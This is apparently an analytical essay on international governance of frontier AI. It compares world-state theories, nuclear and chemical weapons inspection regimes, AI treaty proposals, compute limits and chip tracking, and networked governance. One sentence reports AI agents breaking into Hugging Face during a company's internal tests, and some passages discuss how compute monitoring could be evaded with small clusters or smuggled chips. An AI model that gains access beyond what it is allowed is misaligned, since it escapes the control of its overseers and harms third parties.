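| Type-2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear rivalry in which striking first is safe | Global governance; stronger domestic policing might even make things worse |
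| Type-2b | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the total is devastating | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global governance to stop free-riding, usually without intensive surveillance |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden risk that leads to accidental devastation | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Neither capacity directly, since even well-coordinated actors would go ahead |

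AI could create more than one of these types of vulnerability. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a case, in which the leading developer must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. An AI model that helped almost anyone make a devastating pathogen would be a Type-1 case.

Bostrom thinks two capacities would stabilise most vulnerable worlds. The first is preventive policing that can stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a highly illegal act. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI passes anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. The second capacity is global governance strong enough to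 secure cooperation even when states have powerful reasons to cheat on agreements or refuse to sign them.

Thiel's remark about monitoring every keystroke is therefore close to Bostrom's own description of the response to a Type-1 threat. But the capacity to police individuals is separate from the capacity to prevent arms races between states. National governments could in principle do the policing, and a global body that prevented arms races would not need cameras in people's homes. Its field of authority would not need to be open-ended either, since Bostrom limits the case to problems where failure would devastate civilisation. But it would need authority over unwilling states and some way to stop them from leaving, which are points 1 and 7 of the test.

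Bostrom treats the possibility of a black ball as one reason in favour of both capacities, but he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he argues against waiting for proof, because governments might have years of work to do and only days of warning. This is a good reason to prepare, but it is also a dangerous argument, because a government could use it to justify total surveillance against a threat that nobody has yet seen.

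### Wendt's forecast and Craig's requirement

Wendt thinks a world state is coming whether or not anyone recommends it, and tentatively guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years. He accepts Kavka's point that fear alone will not produce one, so he adds a motive from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, the desire of people and groups to be recognised as having rights of their own. The strong can deny this recognition for a long time, but those denied it keep struggling, so unequal arrangements do not last. Recognition between sovereign states is always incomplete, because in a war one state may kill another's citizens for belonging to the wrong side. Meanwhile, rivalry between states keeps making weapons more destructive and war harder to bear.

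Wendt expects these pressures to move the world through five stages: a system of states without mutual recognition, a society of states that accept each other's sovereignty, a world society, collective security, and finally a world state. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that human agency leaves the outcome open. The theory is also very hard to test. Wendt allows for setbacks and expects progress to outweigh them eventually, so even a century without movement towards a world state would hardly count against it. Even if Wendt is right, a world state that arrives in 2150 will not help govern AI now.

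Craig argues that the world needs such a state, whether or not it will get one. He says only an authority with a monopoly on war-making weapons can reliably and permanently end the danger of nuclear war, because anything weaker leaves some state able to cheat. He traces the idea to Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international politics, who had reached much the same conclusion by 1960. But Morgenthau thought the superpowers would first have to settle their struggle for power, and he had no plan for making them do so. Craig proposes that the great powers compromise before a nuclear war happens. He accepts that people are right to fear a world state becoming an inescapable tyranny, and says they should look for ways to prevent that.

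### Deudney's third form

Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made the present system of states too dangerous, but he denies that the only options are anarchy, where nobody is in charge, and hierarchy, where someone is. A government can kill its own citizens just as a foreign army can, so a world state might solve one security problem but create another. His alternative is "negarchy", an order in which members restrain each other through divided powers and arms control, with no ruler above them. His historical example, in the 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*, is the American Union from 1787 to 1861.

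The publisher's summary of Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) describes his remedy as a "mutually restraining world government". He expects it could stay small because it would have no foreign enemies, and rulers have often used foreign threats to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent. Caplan thought a world tyranny would last because it would have no outside world, whereas Deudney thinks a world government would lack the usual excuse for tyranny for the same reason. Having no enemies might make tyranny both less likely to begin and harder to end.

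Craig replies that the United States would in practice have to lead Deudney's order, since Deudney wants it to be liberal, and that Russia and China, like Stalin, would refuse to join. This is a fair criticism, but both countries might refuse to join Craig's world state too. Craig's more damaging reply is that a body charged with finding every hidden bomb and stopping every attempt to rearm would need strong powers of its own, and might end up as the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

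The American Union also broke down, after a respectable seventy-odd years, in a civil war that began over slavery and the right of states to leave. Its breakdown suggests that mutual restraint can fail when members disagree about something fundamental.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war or a world state

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even though no world state exists. Any Hobbesian prediction that rivals with such weapons would soon destroy each other was wrong. Deterrence, treaties and efforts to stop the spread of the bomb have worked better than Einstein expected.

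Defenders of this case can reply that the world avoided nuclear war by luck. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it, and President Kennedy's view that the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and one in two. But he notes that prominent scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low.

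The fact that the world has gone eighty years without a nuclear war is weak evidence about the annual risk of one. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been less than 2% at an annual risk of 5%, about 45% at 1%, and about 92% at 0.1%. The risk was therefore probably below 5%, but the record is fairly consistent with either of the lower figures. Even a 1% annual risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next eighty years.

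History therefore counts against the claim that danger will drive states to accept a common power, though it does not refute the claim that anarchy is dangerous in the long run. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several US allies still felt too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that nobody could force them to. Craig demands a permanent solution, but the world state he proposes might not be permanent, because it could break apart in a civil war over the weapons it held.

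The Hobbesian worry is more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, and many strategists think this made the rivalry more stable. A country that falls behind in AI may have no comparable deterrent, so it has more reason to race or to sabotage its rival. A developer could also cause a disaster without anyone choosing war, by releasing an unsafe system to stay ahead.

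Baruch's remedy would also be harder to apply to AI. In 1946 one country had the bomb and could offer to give it up, whereas several American and Chinese companies now build advanced AI. An international owner of all dangerous atomic work would have left most of the economy alone, because few businesses need plutonium. But the same AI model can write ordinary software and help someone break into a power grid. An authority that owned every potentially dangerous AI system would therefore control a large and growing part of the world's industry, and its scope would be hard to limit. The case for some common restraint may be stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, but an authority like the one Baruch proposed would be closer to a world government.

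## The case for a treaty agency with a narrow mandate

In September 2026 a group of governments asked for something much weaker than the Authority Baruch had wanted. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal during the UN General Assembly in New York. They want AI to stay under human control, and they think this may require a new international institution with a few specified tasks. Supporters of such an agency accept that AI needs some central oversight, but they want states to agree to each power before the agency can use it.

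### What the September 2026 call asks for

The text, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
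3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and consider a new institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" once AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

These are modest powers. Convening states only means calling a meeting. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into data centres, or just giving national testers a common set of methods. The call does not define the capability thresholds or explain who would make the testing mandatory. It does not propose that the institution license developers or punish anyone.

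Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, as did European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. France joined on 23 September, and two days later Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries. Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported about 30 in early November.

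The United States and China, which lead AI development, were not on the September list, and neither were Britain, Italy and Poland. Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Some of these absences may be weak evidence of a government's views. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for example, said that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. In November Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their AI initiatives could reinforce each other, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations.

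The two largest holdouts are the US and China. The US government has rejected global governance of AI outright. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends a framework centred on the UN and notes that China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese research institutes, as well as foreign universities. This is only weak evidence that China would accept an agency with real access, because a country can support a UN framework and still refuse foreign inspectors.

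Norwegian experts called the appeal toothless. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI, said it had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, NRK). No appeal has real power, so a better test is whether the signatories go on to build something. On 9 November six of them, including France and Canada, joined companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in promising a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) leaves the oversight of developers to national authorities. So far the signatories have moved faster on shared methods than on a new institution.

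### How the nuclear agency works

Supporters of an AI agency most often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The help gives poorer countries a reason to put up with the checks. The Finnish–Norwegian call for oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits hints at a similar bargain.

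Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state keeps accounts of this material and declares them to the agency. Inspectors check the accounts by counting fuel assemblies and taking measurements, and they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits.

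The inspectors know fairly precisely what they are looking for. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of that much separated plutonium within about a month. The figure has stayed the same for decades because the physics of a chain reaction does not change.

If a state cannot explain a discrepancy, the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors can find by majority vote that the state has broken its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported the case to the Council in February 2006. The Council imposed sanctions that December. The IAEA has no troops and cannot order sanctions itself. Any of the Council's five permanent members could have vetoed the sanctions,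 and Baruch had wanted to prevent such vetoes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept safeguards, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency could not copy this arrangement, because the United States and China build most of the systems it would check, and exempting them would leave it with little to inspect.

### How its reach grew after Iraq

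The original safeguards were seriously flawed because inspectors mostly checked what a state had declared. Before 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that its declared material was in place, while Iraq worked on a bomb in other buildings there and at other sites. The programme came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far greater access than any safeguards agreement allowed.

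The IAEA first responded by identifying improvements it could make under its existing agreements, such as sampling dust at declared facilities for traces of secret enrichment. Its Board approved these without asking every state to sign anything new. The agency's lawyers and members concluded that the more intrusive measures needed fresh consent, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can accept or refuse.

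A state that accepts the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol must declare much more than under a standard safeguards agreement, including its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle. Inspectors can ask to visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt do not. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

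This is good evidence that an agency's reach can expand a great deal without the agency having the power to force it. Governments sometimes consented under pressure, though. Since 2011 the main exporting countries have made a protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, a condition for selling the most sensitive enrichment and reprocessing technology. The record is also less reassuring about safety, because six years passed between the discovery in Iraq and the model protocol, and a government with something to hide can still decline to sign.

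### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further in one respect, because any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), carries out the inspection.

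The voting rule favours the accuser. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41 member states on the OPCW's Executive Council (31 states) vote within 12 hours to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and may cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms they enter, but it must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

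No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. Members have preferred private consultations or special missions. Defenders of the procedure say it may deter cheating even when nobody uses it, which is possible but almost impossible to test. Its history at least shows that giving an agency a strong power on paper does not ensure that governments will be willing to use it.

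The timetable for challenge inspections would also work poorly for AI. Removing every chemical trace from a factory in 108 hours is difficult, but a developer could delete a model or copy it to another country in much less time. The inspections would work better for finding hidden chips, which are harder to move.

### Three designs for AI

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts 49 proposals into seven institutional models, ranging from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. It asks whether an AI institution would need to combine several functions, as the IAEA does, and whether it should decide by consensus or by majority. It also warns that comparisons with organisations founded decades ago may underestimate how much has changed. Governments now often prefer extending an existing institution to creating a new one.

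*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the earliest detailed designs, which leaves most of the power with national governments. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. In civil aviation, a UN agency similarly audits how well governments oversee airline safety, and other countries can refuse flights from those that fall short. Other states would likewise penalize countries that failed AI certification, mainly by restricting trade. The design covers only civilian AI, so a government could in principle do dangerous work in a military laboratory without losing its certificate.

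Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) would begin with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, well below what frontier models already use, and would monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide.

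The Finnish–Norwegian call is the newest of the three and much the least specific.

| | Trager and colleagues (2023) | MIRI researchers (2025) | Finnish–Norwegian call (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Oversight standards that states would negotiate | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and monitoring above 10²² | Undefined "capability thresholds" |
| Verification | Audits of national regulators | Tracking of chips, monitored data centres, checks on research and challenge inspections | The institution would "enable" it |
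| Decision rule | The organisation grants or refuses certificates under agreed standards | Technical staff run the system under a council of member states | Not stated |
| Penalty | Loss of the certificate, with trade restrictions by other states | Escalating measures by members, with force as a last resort | None |
| Exit | No special barrier, but leaving would cost a country its certificate | A year's notice, during which the state helps to show that it can no longer build dangerous systems | Not stated |

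The call is too vague to score on the seven-point test, but none of the three powers it names would by itself satisfy any of the points. The IAEA is a useful comparison for the other two.

| Point | IAEA | Trager and colleagues | MIRI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compulsory membership | Absent | Absent in law, though trade restrictions would press states to join | Partly present: states join by treaty, but members could act against outsiders |
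| 2. Open-ended field | Absent: nuclear technology | Mostly absent: civilian AI, but the standards could cover many kinds of harm | Mostly absent: one danger, but with rules for chips, training and research |
| 3. Decides its own limits | Mostly absent: major new powers need each state's consent | Mostly absent: states agree the standards and pass the laws | Partly present: the agreement's bodies could revise thresholds and definitions |
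| 4. Binds dissenters by majority | Partly present: the Board can find a state in breach | Partly present: a country could lose its certificate against its will | Mostly present: members must follow rulings on what they may train |
| 5. Acts on persons and firms | Mostly absent: inspectors enter plants under agreements with the state | Absent: it certifies countries | Partly present: it would monitor firms' data centres, but states would punish offenders |
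| 6. Own force and revenue | Absent | Absent | Mostly absent: members would supply the force |
| 7. No lawful exit | Absent: North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 | Absent | Partly present: a state may leave, but it is not supposed to keep the capability |

All three bodies have a limited purpose, but they differ greatly in power. Trager and colleagues' organisation would be hardly closer to a world government than the IAEA is. The MIRI draft would be considerably closer, and has to be, because its authors believe that a single state that left and built a superintelligence would defeat the whole agreement. Its terms for states that stay out or leave also come close to what Bostrom's argument requires. A narrow mandate is therefore reassuring only on point 2. For anyone who fears a world government, the clauses on revision and withdrawal matter more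 than the statement of purpose.

### Whether a narrow mandate can keep up

Even people who favor a narrow agency may doubt that it would stay effective. Controlling AI would require more frequent rule changes and more intrusive inspections of private work than controlling fissile material, which is rare and has fixed dangerous properties. An agency with a fixed mandate might therefore soon be monitoring the wrong things.

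The problem is clearest with a limit on training computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continues, after m months a limit of T operations will allow a model as good as one that originally needed T × 2^(m/8) operations. That is 8 times the limit after two years and 64 times after four.

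Treaties rarely change that fast. In March 2018 attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals members must declare. Members agreed to add Novichoks in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. It was the first change to the lists since the convention took effect in 1997. Over those 27 months, the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance would have fallen by a factor of about ten at Ho and colleagues' central estimate, making a fixed limit on training compute that much looser. Their range of five to fourteen months for each halving gives a factor of between about four and 42.

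The convention had a partial solution, which an AI treaty could imitate. Its basic ban covers any toxic chemical made or kept for use as a weapon, so Novichoks were illegal even before they were on a list. But this works because the ban depends on what the chemical is for. Most of the worry about AI is that a system will prove dangerous even though its developer meant no harm, so a similar ban would be hard to apply before the damage was done.

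Inspections would have to be more intrusive too. Plutonium is suspicious wherever it is found, but a chip looks the same whether it is running a weather forecast or training a prohibited model. Inspectors would need to know something about the computation, which may be a company's most valuable secret. They would also have to monitor models before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during the company's internal cybersecurity tests. Perspektif lists this among the events that made the debate about oversight urgent. A rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during testing. An agency could have prevented it only by supervising how the company ran its experiments.

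The designers of an agency must choose who can change its rules. If each new rule needs the consent of every member, the agency will probably fall behind. If its staff can change the rules themselves, the agency gains some power to decide its own limits, which is point 3 of the test. The MIRI draft allows the agency some of that power, and still acknowledges that changes in how people develop AI could make the agreement less effective.

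A treaty could leave the agency little discretion over the training limit, and reduce the need for renegotiation, by specifying in advance how the limit will change. Members might agree that it will fall by a fixed percentage every year, or that a new limit takes effect unless a certain number of states object within 90 days. But if a new method made training runs a poor guide to danger, members would have to negotiate again.

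### How far counting chips would help

The usual reply to this objection is that an agency can count chips even if it cannot read every line of code. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which developers might get 40% in practice. Finishing such a training run in 100 days would therefore take about 145,000 H100s and about 200 megawatts of electricity. A site of that size needs its own substation and large cooling systems, and its construction is visible in satellite images.

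The supply chain is narrow as well. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was where its owner said it was. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in a similar way.

Counting also doesn't require reading a company's secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole run. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the record, so they could catch an oversized run without examining every chip. Nobody has tried such a system between rival states, which would have to trust the hardware that took the snapshots.

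Chips are therefore a good basis for controlling the largest training runs, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the limit falls. By the same arithmetic, a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would need about 290 H100s for 100 days. They would draw around 400 kilowatts, no more than a large office building, and could not be detected by satellite. This is why the draft requires even very small clusters to be registered. A cheat with only 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. However, inspectors would have to account for equipment in thousands of universities and ordinary businesses.

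An AI agency would start with an incomplete inventory because many chips are already unaccounted for. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its median estimate was 140,000, nearly enough for the Grok 4 training run if someone could gather them in one place undetected. An agency with inspectors on both sides should track chips better than one country's customs officers can.

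The case for a narrow agency depends heavily on which danger it is supposed to prevent. An agency that monitored only the few dozen largest data centres could probably do its job with powers like the IAEA's, provided the United States and China let it in. It would give governments some warning of the next generation of models, but it would not stop a smaller developer from matching today's models a few years later, and efficiency gains would keep making that cheaper. Members could respond by negotiating something like the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but states could refuse to join, which would protect them from wider inspections and leave gaps in the agency's monitoring.

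## The case for networks instead of a single centre

An agency with one set of rules for AI needs every important state to accept them, so some scholars of international cooperation would rather have national regulators, research institutes, companies and smaller groups of countries share the work, with nobody in overall charge. Such a system looks hard to turn into a world government, since it has no central office whose powers could grow. Its supporters still have to explain how it would deal with a country that ignores everyone else.

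### Three ideas about governing without a centre

In *A New World Order* (2004), the American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter argued that bank supervisors, competition regulators, judges and legislators deal directly with their counterparts in other countries, so states do not act abroad as single units. These government networks exchange information, help each other enforce national laws and bring their rules closer together. Slaughter thought that global problems need global rules, but that a central power strong enough to impose them would threaten liberty. She saw networks as a way out of this dilemma. In a network, the officials who agree on a standard have to put it into effect at home, under their own country's laws.

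The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of a group of rich countries founded in 1974, is a standard example of a regulatory network. Its decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted its 1988 minimum capital standard for banks.

The political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" in a 2004 study of plant genetic resources, such as seeds and crop varieties. Separate agreements on farming, biodiversity, trade and patents all affected who owned these resources, and none had authority over the others. Raustiala and Victor claimed that this changes how rules develop, because governments take an issue to whichever body suits them, negotiators have to work around existing treaties, and countries often sort out the inconsistencies later, in practice. In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert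 Keohane and Victor went further and argued that a loose set of institutions could have advantages over a single comprehensive treaty, which governments had failed to achieve. They argued that the looser arrangement could adapt more easily and let groups of countries move at different speeds.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, in which many independent centres each make decisions within their own area. Her research on American police forces in the 1970s found that small and medium-sized departments usually patrolled neighbourhoods better than large ones, while crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. In 2010 she applied the idea to climate change, arguing that cities, regions and countries could start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty and learn from each other's experiments. She did not claim that local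 action alone would be enough.

These ideas differ in how much power the individual bodies have. Slaughter's regulators take all their authority from national law, while Ostrom's centres make and enforce their own rules. A regime complex can include both, along with treaty organisations such as the IAEA. Someone who favours a regime complex for AI could therefore also support an inspection agency, as long as it had no authority over the other institutions.

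### How supporters apply the idea to AI

Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, give three reasons why a regime complex would suit AI. Governments have to explain the science, widen access to the technology and regulate its military use all at once, and dividing these tasks makes more sense than giving them all to one institution. Membership can also vary, with the whole UN handling some issues and a few capable countries handling others. Finally, work can begin before anyone has ratified a treaty, through voluntary principles that may later become law. Klein and Patrick accept that such a system can leave gaps, and that rivals such as the United States and China may set up competing bodies. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

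*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2025) compares good AI governance to the internet, which it calls a "network of networks". Data can take another route if one connection fails. Similarly, if several groups work on the same AI problem, some can fail without stopping the others, and the duplication creates natural experiments. The paper also cites Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network grows with the square of its size, because n members can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten institutes have 45 possible links, and a hundred have 4,950. But somebody has to maintain those links, which is one reason networks often end up with a central secretariat.

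Redundancy helps evaluators discover dangers. If three evaluators test a model independently, and each has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. That chance would be higher if they used the same tests or depended on the same company for access.

Having many independent decision-makers can make a danger harder to contain. If each of 20 countries independently had a 5% chance of letting a reckless developer operate, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a network would be much better at spotting a dangerous model than at preventing anyone from building one.

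The Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier AI prompted a newer version of the internet comparison. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, agrees with the call that governments should require independent testing but is wary of its proposal for a new international institution. He is mainly concerned that too few public bodies can test a frontier model themselves, so governments risk relying on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies. He wants many countries to build their own expertise and then connect it.

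He points out that nobody runs the internet as a whole. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that identify connected devices, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the domain name system. Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was disorganised. A coordination centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world cybersecurity authority. Other countries, companies and universities set up incident-response teams, and in 1990 a group of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) to share what they learned.

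Komaitis wants AI evaluators in London and Nairobi to produce results that other evaluators can compare and reproduce. The Nairobi team might notice risks involving local languages or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Having local evaluators would also give a country more practical sovereignty, because its government could judge for itself which AI risks to accept.

Komaitis acknowledges that AI is very different from the internet, with much more concentrated infrastructure. The difference in incentives may matter even more. A network operator that ignores the internet's technical standards cuts itself off from everyone else, and the victim of a cyberattack usually wants help. But a developer that skips a safety test keeps its customers and may reach the market before its rivals. Game theorists call the network operator's situation a coordination problem, because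 nobody gains by breaking the shared rule alone. The developer's is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the rule whatever the others do. The internet's history is therefore good evidence that networks can agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, but weak evidence that they can persuade a developer to give one up.

Politics affected even the security network. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, after US export restrictions made it legally risky to share some information with the company.

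### The institutions that already exist

AI already has the beginnings of a regime complex, and most of its international parts produce information or promises. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest to Slaughter's model. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists its ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced in December 2025 that the network had a new name and that Britain would coordinate it.

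The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full capabilities. The network cannot demand access to a model or block its release. This weakness probably helps explain why the US institute was still a member that July, even though the US government had rejected global AI governance. China is not a member, which is a serious gap.

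The UN has two bodies that cover only non-military uses of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. It first met in July 2026, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026). Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was principal researcher for the UN advisory body whose recommendations led to the panel. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments and other participants discuss policy.

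The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced a binding treaty on AI. Countries that join must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It has no inspectors or penalties, but countries report to a conference of all the treaty's members.

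The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024, and 16 countries and the EU signed in the first year. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists a new signature in June 2026 but no date of entry into force for the EU, so the convention seems not to have taken effect by then.

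The newest part is the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. The text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to having ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Signatories also want to share information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help.

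The Dutch text lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), citing a Canadian government announcement, names only six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds that others may still sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limit on risk that developers could be found to have exceeded.

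None of these arrangements comes close to being a world government. The Council of Europe convention would bind its parties, but countries choose whether to join and may leave. Most of the power over AI in this system belongs to national governments and the EU, whose AI Act lets regulators fine companies. Both are centres in Ostrom's sense because they can make and enforce rules.

### What a centre gains and loses

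*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single institution with a fragmented system. A central body's main advantage is political power. The World Trade Organization became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental agreements have no comparable centre and have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, and countries took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment that dealt with them.

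Centralisation also saves money and makes it easier to take part, because a poor country or a small charity can follow one institution much more easily than dozens. The concern about participation looks stronger now than in 2020. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries were party to none.

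Central institutions tend to be slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be especially difficult, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and private companies know more than governments do.

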